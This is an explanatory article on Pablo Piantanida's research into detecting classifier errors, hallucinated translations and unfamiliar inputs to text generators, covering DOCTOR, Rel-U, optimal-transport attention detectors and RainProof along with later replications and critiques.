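# Pablo Piantanida's research on hallucination and uncertainty in language models

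## Background: detecting when a classifier is wrong

Pablo Piantanida is an information theorist who studies how to tell when a machine learning system's output deserves trust. He is a full professor at CentraleSupélec, part of Université Paris-Saclay, and directs the International Laboratory on Learning Systems (ILLS), a Montréal laboratory of the French research agency CNRS. Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, also lists him as an associate academic member on its profile page, *Pablo Piantanida*. He studied electrical engineering in Buenos Aires, received a doctorate from Université Paris-Sud in 2007, and worked on compression, coding and security before moving to machine learning. He writes on his home page, *Pablo Piantanida*, that he aims to develop "rigorous techniques based on information measures" for building safe and trustworthy AI.

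A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" for a photograph or "positive" for a review. It always gives an answer, even when it has no good basis for one. Most neural classifiers first compute soft probabilities, one for every class, and then pick the class with the largest. An uncertainty score combines numbers like these into a single number for each output, meant to be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold. When the score exceeds it, the system abstains, meaning that it withholds the output or passes it to a person. A lower threshold stops more errors but also makes the system abstain on more correct answers, so the right setting depends on how harmful errors and abstentions are.

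Researchers often use AUROC to compare two scores without choosing a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Piantanida and his co-authors applied these ideas first to classifiers, where they are easier to see, and later to systems that write, including large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text and writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. In systems that write, the error to detect is hallucination, which is fluent but unsupported output. A hallucination in translation is a sentence detached from its source, while in LLMs it is usually a false or invented statement.

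### Calibration, error detection and unfamiliar inputs

An uncertainty score can be good at three different jobs, and the names get mixed up constantly.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. As Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, if a calibrated model gives a set of inputs a 40% probability of belonging to some class, about 40% of them should belong to it. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

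Error detection requires uncertainty scores that are higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help find mistakes because it is the same for every prediction. A classifier that reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong is poorly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two values catches every error.

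Real systems also show, in less extreme form, that calibration can be a poor guide to how well a method detects errors. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors for LLMs, a well-calibrated method had an AUROC of only 0.527, while a badly calibrated one came second of six with 0.638. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good error detection either. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), the most accurate of four baseline methods had an accuracy of 0.767, but the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) detected its mistakes with an AUROC of just 0.584.

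Zhu and colleagues found that many popular calibration methods made error detection worse for image classifiers. These methods often correct overconfidence by lowering average confidence to match accuracy, which can shrink the gap in confidence between right and wrong predictions.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify inputs that are statistically far from a model's training data, regardless of what the classifier predicts for them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with full confidence. Conversely, the classifier can be uncertain about an input that resembles its training data, such as a blurry photograph of an ordinary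 cat. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard detector, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes, reached an AUROC of 0.537. The network had not learned the features that distinguish cats from dogs because its training never required them.

The confusion matters in practice because researchers often use OOD benchmarks as safety tests. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that these benchmarks reward a detector for accepting familiar inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong. If the goal is to stop wrong answers, the benchmark should measure how well the detector catches them.

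### DOCTOR

*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021), a NeurIPS paper with Piantanida as last author, presents a method for detecting when a classifier is wrong. The method is for classifiers that the user can't inspect or retrain, where only the soft probabilities are visible.

The derivation starts from an ideal detector. Write Pe(x) for the true probability that the classifier's label for input x is wrong. Anyone who knew Pe(x) could do no better than to reject the prediction whenever Pe(x) / (1 − Pe(x)), the odds of an error, exceeded a threshold. Nobody knows Pe(x). DOCTOR replaces it with something computable from the soft probabilities p₁, …, p_C of the C classes:

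g(x) = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_C²

reject when (1 − g(x)) / g(x) > γ

Here γ is the threshold, and g is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the model's probabilities agree. They differ with probability 1 − g, so the ratio is the odds that they differ.

Suppose there are four classes. For soft probabilities of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the squares sum to 0.9412 and the ratio is 0.0588 / 0.9412, or about 0.06. For (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the squares sum to 0.30 and the ratio is 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.33. With a threshold of 1, the system would accept the first prediction and reject the second.

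Granese and colleagues prove that the true error probability lies between 1 − √g − Δ and 1 − g + Δ. The term Δ grows with the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones. It equals 2√(2·KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard information-theoretic measure of that mismatch. If there were no mismatch, the chance of an error would be between 3% and 6% in the first example and between 45% and 70% in the second. But when a classifier is confidently wrong, its probabilities are far from the true ones, so Δ is large and the bounds are almost useless.

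The main experiment used pre-trained networks on four image datasets and three sets of text reviews. The natural baseline rejects a prediction when its largest soft probability is too low. The paper also includes a second version of DOCTOR that uses this probability in the odds formula instead of the sum of squares. The table gives the share of correct predictions that each method rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of errors, so lower is better.

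| Dataset | Top probability | Top probability, odds form | DOCTOR, sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 18.2% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 40.5% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 45.8% | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| SVHN (images) | 38.6% | 39.7% | 38.6% |
| Amazon Fashion (reviews) | 50.1% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
| Amazon Software (reviews) | 86.6% | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| IMDb (reviews) | 61.7% | 54.4% | 54.2% |

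On images, the methods score almost the same. The reported gains on reviews are large, but they are weak evidence for the sum of squares because the first two columns of figures differ when they should be identical. Turning a probability into odds doesn't change the order of the predictions, yet the columns are 24 points apart on Amazon Fashion. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, noticed discrepancies of this kind and suspect numerical imprecision, since the DOCTOR experiments tried only a limited number of thresholds.

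DOCTOR performs better when the user can compute gradients through the network. It then shifts the input very slightly, in a direction given by the gradient of its own score, and scores the shifted version. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of correct predictions that were wrongly rejected from 17.9% to 13.9%, compared with 18.4% for ODIN, an earlier detector based on the top probability. AUROC rose from 0.940 to 0.952. The researchers had no separate validation data and chose the settings that did well on average across these same benchmarks, which may slightly inflate the results.

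Cattelan and Silva also ran an independent test on 84 image classifiers. Without tuning, the sum of squares was not meaningfully better than the top probability on any of them. Rescaling the network's raw outputs before computing the probabilities helped many of the classifiers, and it improved both scores about equally. Jaeger and colleagues had likewise found that the plain top probability was the best method overall when they compared scores from several fields. DOCTOR's lasting contribution is probably its explicit definition of an ideal detector and an approximation to it, more than the particular formula.

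### Rel-U and the confusions that matter

Like the top probability, the sum of squares ignores which classes are involved. Suppose a model gives one image 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat, and another image 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for truck. DOCTOR's ratio is 0.48 / 0.52, or about 0.92, for both. But if the model often confuses dogs with cats and rarely mistakes a dog for a truck, the first prediction is more likely to be wrong.

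Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, again with Piantanida, answer this with a score named Rel-U, which they presented at ICLR 2024. It gives every pair of classes its own weight:

s(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

The weight dᵢⱼ measures how suspicious it is for the model to split its probability between classes i and j. Setting every weight between different classes to 1 gives 1 − g, so DOCTOR is a special case. In the example above, with made-up weights of 1 for dog and cat and 0.1 for dog and truck, the scores are 0.48 and 0.048.

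The weights come from a stock of inputs with known labels, which the researchers divide into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. Up to a constant, for two different classes,

dᵢⱼ = max(0, λ · average of pᵢpⱼ over errors − (1 − λ) · average of pᵢpⱼ over correct predictions)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two groups. The product pᵢpⱼ is large when the model hesitates between i and j. A pair therefore earns a high weight if that hesitation is typical of errors and rare among correct predictions. There is no iterative training, only averages. On CIFAR-10, most misclassified dogs ended up as cats and vice versa, and the learned weights pick out that pair. (The paper prints its detection rule with the inequality reversed, flagging low scores as errors. Its own training objective makes high scores the suspicious ones.)

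Dadalto and colleagues compared the methods on 20 combinations of network, dataset and training recipe. They set each threshold to keep 95% of correct predictions and measured the share of errors each method failed to catch. The DOCTOR table uses the opposite convention, so the percentages in the two papers can't be compared. Rel-U was best in 11 of the 20 combinations and tied for best in three more. On a DenseNet trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10, it missed 18.3% of errors, compared with 21.5% for DOCTOR and 32.7% for the top probability. When the same network was trained with a recipe that blends images together, Rel-U did much worse than DOCTOR, missing 37.6% of errors compared with 24.5%. Overall AUROC was similar for all the methods, so Rel-U's benefit is mostly at strict settings like this one.

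Calibration can help error detection, at least when a network's probabilities start out badly calibrated. On a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, DOCTOR missed 76.0% of errors and Rel-U missed 51.7%. The researchers calibrated the network by rescaling its raw outputs, which reduced its ECE from 0.41 to 0.03. DOCTOR then missed 55.4% of errors and Rel-U missed 53.0%, so calibration removed most of Rel-U's lead on this network.

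Rel-U is also less convenient than DOCTOR because it needs labelled mistakes to learn from. A few hundred to a few thousand examples are enough, according to Dadalto and colleagues. So few seem to be enough because the formula is simple. A small neural network that they trained on the same examples missed 37.3% of errors on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, about twice as many as Rel-U.

### From labels to sentences

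DOCTOR had already dealt with text, but only as input to a classifier that assigned class labels to the reviews. Researchers close to this work treat uncertainty in output text as unsettled. Nicolas Thome, a Sorbonne professor on leave at Piantanida's laboratory, closed a December 2025 talk, *Uncertainty Quantification (UQ) in AI*, with a list of open problems that included which uncertainty score to use for LLMs.

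One difficulty with language models is that they generate a sentence token by token, so a detector has to combine probabilities from many steps, each covering tens of thousands of possible tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens is a natural approach, but it gives longer sentences lower scores. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give a sentence probability of about 0.12, and forty give about 0.015, even though the probability at each step is the same. Averaging avoids this but can obscure the one token that matters, such as a wrong date in an otherwise routine sentence. Rel-U's weights for pairs of classes are also hard to apply to text. Ten classes make 45 pairs, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens makes about 1.25 billion, and whether swapping one token for another does any harm depends on the rest of the sentence. Piantanida's later detectors use other methods, such as examining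 attention patterns in translation or comparing a model's behaviour with a stored collection of ordinary cases.

Wording creates another problem, because a question can have many correct answers that differ only in phrasing, whereas a photograph in CIFAR-10 has one correct label. Suppose a model puts all its probability on Canberra being the capital of Australia, split equally among four phrasings. If DOCTOR treated each phrasing as a class, g would be 0.25 and the ratio would be 3. That is higher than the 2.33 of the badly undecided example, even though only the phrasing is uncertain here.

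The most serious problem is that a model can be confident and wrong. It learns which text is likely, and a likely sentence can be false. If it has learned a common misconception, it may give the false answer a probability of 0.97 and repeat it every time someone asks. DOCTOR's ratio for this confident hallucination would be about 0.06, well within the range it accepts. Using a second model as a judge doesn't necessarily help. One detector in *HalluScan* uses a model trained to predict whether one text follows from another, and 74% of its scores fell between 0.9 and 1.0 whether or not the output contained a hallucination. Such models tend to score fluent text highly even when the content is wrong.

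## Detecting hallucinated translations from attention patterns

Hallucination is easier to identify in translation than in question answering because there is always a source sentence that the output should match. Token probabilities can miss confident errors, so *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) instead examines which parts of the source the system used while generating the translation. Piantanida co-authored the paper, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2023.

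### Cross-attention

The paper deals with encoder-decoder models. The encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors, one per token. The decoder then writes the translation one token at a time, giving each source token a weight at every step. These cross-attention weights add up to 1 and are supposed to show how much each source token contributes to the next output token.

At each step, a model computes many sets of weights in parallel units called heads, which sit in several layers. Guerreiro and colleagues average the weights over the heads in the last decoder layer, then over all the output tokens. This gives a single distribution over the source tokens for the whole translation.

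A good translation normally draws on most of the source sentence, so its attention is spread out. When the output is detached from the source, attention often concentrates on a few irrelevant tokens, such as a full stop or the end-of-sentence marker. Earlier researchers had noticed this and written rules of thumb for it, one of which measures the share of source words whose total attention falls below 0.2. Guerreiro and colleagues start from the broader hypothesis that a hallucination's attention, whatever form it takes, should be unusual compared with that of good translations. A detector based on this hypothesis needs no labelled hallucinations, but it needs a way to measure the distance between two distributions.

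### Measuring the distance with optimal transport

Optimal transport supplies one. Picture each distribution as piles of earth sitting on the source tokens. The distance between two distributions is the least it costs to reshape one set of piles into the other:

W(μ, ν) = min Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j) · γ(i, j)

Here γ(i, j) is the amount of earth that moves from token i to token j, and c(i, j) is the cost of moving one unit between them. The minimum runs over every plan that starts from μ and ends with ν. Mathematicians call W the Wasserstein distance.

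The simplest detector, Wass-to-Unif, measures the distance from a translation's attention π to a perfectly even spread over the n source tokens. Every move costs 1, however far apart the tokens are, so the distance is just the amount of mass that has to move:

W = ½ Σᵢ |πᵢ − 1/n|

A translation is more suspicious the further its attention is from an even spread over the source tokens. In a source sentence of four tokens, an even spread puts 0.25 on each. If the attention is (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), the top token is 0.60 above its even share and the other three are each 0.20 below, so the distance is 0.6. If the attention is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), two tokens are each 0.05 above and two are each 0.05 below, so the distance is 0.1.

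An even spread is an arbitrary standard, however, because a good translation need not use all tokens equally. Wass-to-Data replaces it with a reference set, a stored collection of the same model's attention distributions on ordinary inputs. For the main experiment, the researchers stored the distributions of 250,000 translations that an automatic quality metric had rated highly. To score a new translation, the detector selects up to 1,000 stored cases whose translations are within 10% of the new one's length, measures the distance to each, and averages the four smallest distances. A normal translation therefore has to resemble only a few of the stored cases.

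Wass-to-Data also uses a different transport cost, which increases with the distance that mass moves along the sentence. Suppose the new translation's attention is again (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), and one stored case has its peak on the second token while another has it on the fourth. Both comparisons require moving 0.8 of the mass, so a flat cost gives 0.8 for each, while a cost based on position gives 0.8 and 2.4. Using position raised AUROC from 0.818 to 0.842, and matching by length raised it from 0.807 to 0.842. The quality filter mattered much less, as AUROC was still 0.833 with stored translations of any quality. This suggests that hallucinations look different from ordinary bad translations as well as from good ones.

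The combined detector, Wass-Combo, first computes the distance to uniform, which takes little compute. If that distance is above the 99.9th percentile for good translations, the detector rescales it and uses it as the score. Otherwise, it uses Wass-to-Data. A weighted average of the two scores did worse than Wass-to-Data alone at every weighting the researchers tried.

### The German–English test

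The test set comes from Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, who trained a German–English system and searched about 1.3 million of its translations for likely failures. They ran a range of existing detectors and quality metrics, took the 250 worst cases according to each, and added a sample from the rest of each method's bottom 5,000. Professional translators then annotated the resulting 3,415 translations. They found 294 hallucinations, 1,073 translations with other errors and 2,048 correct ones. Mistranslated names and missing passages count as other errors. The hallucinations are of three types:

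- Oscillatory (86 cases): the output repeats words or phrases by mistake, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."
- Strongly detached (90 cases): the output keeps only a thin link to the source. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a description of a Stockholm hotel near the station.
- Fully detached (118 cases): nothing of the source survives. An invitation to move into the rooms, open the windows and breathe deeply became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

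The table compares the attention detectors with two older detectors that also use only the translation model, and with two external models. CometKiwi was trained on more than a million human judgements to predict translation quality. LaBSE, trained on more than 20 billion sentences, learned to pick out a sentence's true translation from alternatives. False alarms are the share of non-hallucinated translations that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 90% of hallucinations. The other columns give AUROC.

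| Detector | False alarms | All types | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored source words | 72.8% | 0.794 | 0.958 | 0.774 | 0.595 |
| Average token log-probability | 59.0% | 0.834 | 0.956 | 0.802 | 0.711 |
| Wass-to-Unif | 72.2% | 0.804 | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.698 |
| Wass-to-Data | 48.2% | 0.842 | 0.882 | 0.776 | 0.878 |
| Wass-Combo | 47.6% | 0.872 | 0.966 | 0.789 | 0.857 |
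| CometKiwi (external) | 53.6% | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.930 |
| LaBSE (external) | 26.9% | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.897 | 0.846 |

Wass-Combo is the best overall of the detectors that need no external model, mostly because of its advantage on oscillatory hallucinations. On fully detached hallucinations, it barely improves on the average log-probability, which any translation system already produces, and on strongly detached ones it does slightly worse. LaBSE, an external model, clearly beats it on every type except oscillatory hallucinations.

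The 47.6% false alarm rate is less serious than it seems because it was measured on a pool of suspicious translations, and about a third of the non-hallucinated ones contain other errors that a user might want to stop anyway. Guerreiro and colleagues also tried a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary translations. Most fully detached hallucinations still exceeded it, but many of the other two types did not. If 0.2% of translations are hallucinations, the low end of earlier estimates, at most one in five translations flagged at this threshold would be a hallucination.

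The detector misses cases where the system copies the German sentence instead of translating it, because attention still moves along the source in the normal way. Comparing the output with the source text would catch these. The detector also misses mild repetitions such as "in design and design".

The composition of the test set makes the figures less certain. Both older detectors in the table helped select the translations, so the set over-represents both their false alarms and the hallucinations they catch, and it's hard to tell which effect is larger. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, count 104 occurrences of the sentence about the friendly staff among the hallucinated outputs. If most of those are in the fully detached group, the high scores there partly measure how well a detector recognises that one sentence.

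The researchers also tested Wass-Combo on two language pairs that had no hallucination labels. They counted a translation as a hallucination if at least two of three annotators had given it the lowest possible quality score. For Romanian–English, where nearly all 237 hallucinations were fully detached, Wass-Combo had an AUROC of 0.988. For Nepali–English, where nearly all were oscillatory, it had 0.902, while the average log-probability had 0.264. A score so far below 0.5 means that the model usually assigned these repetitive outputs a higher probability than its other translations. There were only 30 such cases, but a probability threshold lets this kind of hallucination through.

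### A retest on a newer model

Dale, Voita and colleagues at Meta (2023) reported a much less favourable result in *HalOmi*. They had professional translators annotate output from NLLB, a multilingual translation model, in 18 translation directions. They scored detectors with a version of AUROC that also rewards ranking severe hallucinations above partial ones. Wass-Combo averaged 0.53, close to guessing, compared with 0.79 for the average log-probability. Wass-Combo did better on omissions, where the translation leaves out part of the source, scoring 0.71.

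The main change was the translation model. A faulty reimplementation is unlikely to be the cause, since Dale and colleagues came within two points of the original AUROC figures on the original German–English data. The choice of languages is also an unlikely cause, since *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) reports a German–English score of 0.65 for the attention detector and 0.90 for the average log-probability.

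In NLLB, most heads put about 75% of their attention on the end-of-sentence token. This pattern would look like a hallucination in the older model, but it is routine in NLLB. It probably has little effect on the output, because the vector attached to that token is about ten times smaller than the others. Dale and colleagues conclude that attention is a fragile guide to what a model uses. ALTI, a method that estimates each token's contribution instead of relying on its attention weight, scored 0.74 on the same hallucinations. Deleting the end-of-sentence token and rescaling the rest did not improve Wass-Combo's score, which stayed at 0.52.

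Optimal transport can also work without attention. Huang and colleagues use it to match the words of a translation with those of its source, based on LaBSE vectors, and add an empty "null" word to match anything without a counterpart. A translation is more suspicious when more of it is matched to the null word. The method averaged 0.79 across the 18 directions and needs no access to the translation model.

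### Which layers carry the signal

Guerreiro and colleagues used only the last decoder layer. In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) examined all six layers, numbered L0 to L5, on 3,414 of the same German–English translations. For fully detached hallucinations, the distance to uniform was nearly useless in L0, with an AUROC of 0.584. The AUROC stayed above 0.93 from L1 to L4, peaking at 0.946 in L2, and dropped to 0.750 in L5. For strongly detached and repetitive translations, L5 was worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.461 and 0.374 respectively.

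So the layer used in the original detector appears to be the misleading one. But the two papers compute the distance differently, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Onyshchuk and colleagues use a distance that depends on how far apart tokens are in the sentence, and they score the attention at every output step before averaging. Guerreiro and colleagues average the attention first. If a decoder puts 0.85 of its attention on the first of four source tokens, then 0.85 on the second, and so on to the end, its average attention over the four steps is uniform, even though each step is 0.6 from uniform when all positions count as equally far apart. The last layer's attention is sharp in both good and bad translations, so step-by-step scores barely distinguish them there. Averaging first distinguishes a decoder that moves through the sentence from one that keeps attending to the same tokens.

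Attention seems to get stuck when a model hallucinates a translation. In correct translations, it shifts quickly between source tokens for roughly the first quarter of the output and then settles, whereas in hallucinated ones it is narrow from the first step and moves less throughout. One passage in the paper describes low concentration as the warning sign, but the paper's measurements show the opposite. A new score that measures how consistently the decoder returns to the same source token reached 0.957 on fully detached hallucinations, the best result in the study. Because the pattern appears so early, a system might be able to stop a bad translation before finishing it, though the study didn't test this.

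The reference set worked better than the uniform standard on the harder types. Its AUROC was 0.770 for strongly detached translations and 0.790 for repetitive ones, compared with 0.629 and 0.568 for the distance to uniform. Its performance also did not drop sharply in L5.

The method hardly transferred to summarization. On 1,116 news summaries from two collections, a detector using attention from the model T5-base had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) of 57.2% on one collection and 57.6% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. MiniCheck, a model trained to check facts against a document, had 69.9% and 74.3%. The detector's scores overstate its accuracy because the researchers chose its threshold using the same summaries they tested it on. They also ran the summaries through a second model, so at least one of the two models was processing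 text it hadn't written, and its attention could not show how the errors arose.

Onyshchuk and colleagues attribute the failure to the kind of error. Cross-attention can reveal that a model has stopped using its source, but not that it has misread the source. If an article reports that profits rose from two million to three million and the summary says they fell, the model may still have attended to the right figures.

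### Why the method doesn't carry over to most LLMs

Most current LLMs have no cross-attention to measure because they are decoder-only. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how LLM research moved to this design from encoder-decoder models. A decoder-only model processes its prompt and answer as one continuous text. At each step, its self-attention covers all the text so far, including the instructions, the source sentence and the part of the translation already written.

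The weights on the source therefore no longer add up to 1, and rescaling them so that they do can hide how little attention the source receives. Suppose the four source tokens receive 0.06, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.04, and the remaining 0.80 goes elsewhere. After rescaling, the distribution is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), the same as in the earlier healthy example. *AggTruth* (2025), a detector based on attention to a supplied passage, also has to handle weights that don't add up to 1, and one of its remedies is to add an extra entry for the missing weight.

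LLMs have a problem similar to NLLB's end-of-sentence problem, in that certain tokens, known as attention sinks, receive a disproportionate share of attention. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) find that sinks are closely associated with hallucination and that earlier attention-based detectors implicitly depend on them. Sinks are therefore a possible signal, but a detector has to learn how to interpret them.

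Many LLM tasks have no source text. For example, a question about the capital of Australia does not contain the answer, so even perfect attention to the question would not show whether the model's reply is true.

When an LLM works from a source text, its errors are often too small to show up in a sentence-level average. Vasileva and Sim, who work for a translation company, describe an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" that an LLM translated into Dutch with the words "North Korea's" added. Their evaluation system has no access to the translation model's attention, so they use word alignment instead and flag any two consecutive words without a counterpart in the source. On a test set of such small additions, this method found 77% of them, but only 22% of its flags were correct. Most of the false alarms came from imperfect alignment and ordinary variation in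 wording, and a few were helpful expansions, such as spelling out an abbreviation.

The distance to uniform can still be useful inside an LLM if there are answers labeled right or wrong to learn from, which the translation detectors did not need. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each self-attention head is from an even spread, using Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of optimal transport, and trains a simple classifier on these measurements to tell right answers from wrong ones. On three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, its AUROC was about 0.84 on trivia questions and 0.78 to 0.80 on questions that require combining several facts.

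## Screening unfamiliar inputs to text generators

Translation systems can also fail because the input is unlike anything in their training data. When researchers gave a Spanish–English system sentences in Catalan, it often copied them instead of translating, and it turned "Açò és un peix" ("This is a fish") into a long string of the letter A. These examples come from *Rainproof* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022), which appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2023. Its method, RainProof, tries to detect such out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs so that the system can abstain.

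Like DOCTOR, the detector uses only the model's soft probabilities, not its internal states. In a text generator, these probabilities form one distribution over the vocabulary at each step. Because the detector has no examples of out-of-distribution inputs, Darrin and colleagues set its threshold using only ordinary inputs, letting about 80% of them pass.

### How RainProof scores an output

Without a reference set, RainProof measures how far each next-token distribution lies from uniform. Its main measure is the Rényi divergence:

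D_α(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) · log₂ Σᵢ pᵢ^α / qᵢ^(α−1)

Here p is the model's distribution, q is the distribution for comparison, and α is the order, which controls how much likely tokens count relative to unlikely ones. If q is uniform over n tokens, the formula at order 2 becomes

D₂ = log₂ [n · (p₁² + … + pₙ²)]

which contains the same sum of squares as DOCTOR. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the two distributions from the DOCTOR example give log₂(4 × 0.9412), or about 1.91 bits, for (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and log₂(4 × 0.30), or about 0.26 bits, for (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A uniform distribution would give 0 and complete certainty would give 2.

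RainProof averages these values over all steps, so an output with just those two steps would score about 1.09. The researchers also tried the minimum, the maximum and the standard deviation, but the plain average worked best.

The paper is inconsistent about which scores are suspicious. Its printed rule flags high scores, which indicate distributions far from uniform, yet it also describes the score as the model's average uncertainty, which should be greatest near uniform. In the translation experiments, higher scores go with worse translations and higher likelihood goes with better ones, at least on ordinary inputs. The score used there therefore probably increases as the distributions get closer to uniform, the opposite of the printed rule.

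With a reference set, RainProof averages the distributions from all the steps of an output into one. It does this in advance for a set of ordinary inputs and stores the results. The score for a new output is the divergence between its average and the nearest stored one. Storing more than about 1,200 examples made little difference.

Averaging first loses information about how certain the model was at each step. Suppose a model gives one token 0.97 at the first step and a different token 0.97 at the second, with 0.01 on each of the other three tokens. Each step is 1.91 bits from uniform, but their average, (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01), is only 0.94 bits from it. The researchers found that measuring the distance from uniform after averaging could not detect OOD inputs. Comparison with stored examples still works because the average retains which tokens the model gave high probability.

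Darrin and colleagues recommend an order of 0.5 when there is no reference set and found that values near 0 work best when there is one, though order 2 makes the arithmetic easy. Low orders give unlikely tokens much more influence. For example, squaring a probability of 0.01 gives 0.0001, while taking its square root gives 0.1. The paper also tests the Fisher–Rao distance, another way to compare distributions, which usually did slightly worse.

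### Translation and dialogue experiments

The translation tests used small models that each translate one language into English. To test language shifts, the researchers gave the Spanish model Catalan, Portuguese and French, the German model Dutch and French, and the Dutch model Afrikaans. To test domain shifts, they kept each model's usual language and switched to medical or parliamentary texts. The dialogue tests used DialoGPT, fine-tuned on task-oriented conversations, and the unfamiliar inputs included phone calls, meetings and everyday chat.

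The baselines include the top probability and the log-likelihood of the chosen tokens, both averaged over the output. Another baseline, energy, uses the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. COMET-QE is an external model that estimates translation quality. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's internal features with those of a reference set, so it needs more access to the model than RainProof does. The table gives AUROC.

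| Detector | Language shifts | Domain shifts | Dialogue shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainProof, no reference set | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Top probability | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| COMET-QE | 0.71 | 0.73 | – |
| RainProof, reference set | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The reference set helps most in dialogue. The version that uses it does badly on closely related languages, with an AUROC of 0.70 for Catalan, compared with 0.91 for the version without it. Even the better detectors reject many ordinary inputs when the threshold is strict. At a threshold that catches 95% of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, the version without a reference set rejected 25% of ordinary inputs in the language tests and 62% in the domain tests.

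Results on larger models were weaker. The researchers tested BLOOMZ, an instruction-following LLM, using German as the unfamiliar language because its developers had not specifically trained it on German. Without a reference set, RainProof had an AUROC of 0.58, about the same as the top probability. With one, it reached 0.71, compared with 0.66 for the Mahalanobis distance, but it would still have rejected about 80% of ordinary inputs to catch 95% of the German ones. "Unfamiliar" is also harder to define for a model trained on a hundred languages than for one trained on two.

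### Good detection can make the output worse

The paper's most important finding is that a filter can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still make the system's output worse. Unfamiliar inputs can be easy to translate. The German model scored 52.2 on medical texts and only 34.1 on ordinary news in BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. RainProof with a reference set distinguished the two kinds of text well, with an AUROC of 0.90. But it discarded 62% of the medical texts, mostly ones the model had translated well, so the average BLEU of the remaining medical texts was only 43.6.

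The next table shows how both versions of RainProof handled several kinds of unfamiliar input, using thresholds that removed about 20% of ordinary inputs.

| Unfamiliar input | BLEU before filtering | Removed, no reference set | BLEU of the rest | Removed, reference set | BLEU of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German medical | 52.2 | 7% | 54.6 | 62% | 43.6 |
| Spanish medical | 59.4 | 20% | 64.1 | 95% | 44.5 |
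| Spanish parliamentary | 33.2 | 54% | 41.8 | 89% | 34.2 |
| Catalan | 15.7 | 82% | 22.1 | 51% | 20.2 |
| Portuguese | 15.4 | 93% | 38.0 | 65% | 23.3 |

With the reference set, the filter discarded nearly all the Spanish medical texts, which the model translated about as well as everyday sentences, but kept half of the Catalan, which the model could barely translate. Without a reference set, the filter removed far more Catalan than medical text, as a user would want.

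The German medical row also conflicts with the detection results. Without a reference set, the filter removed 20% of ordinary news and only 7% of the medical texts. A score that does this can't have an AUROC above about 0.82, but the paper reports 0.86 for the same pair. This may be because the detection experiment flagged confident outputs and the filtering experiment flagged uncertain ones. If so, the two results describe different filters, and RainProof's high AUROC on domain shifts and its good effect on translation quality can't be credited to the same one.

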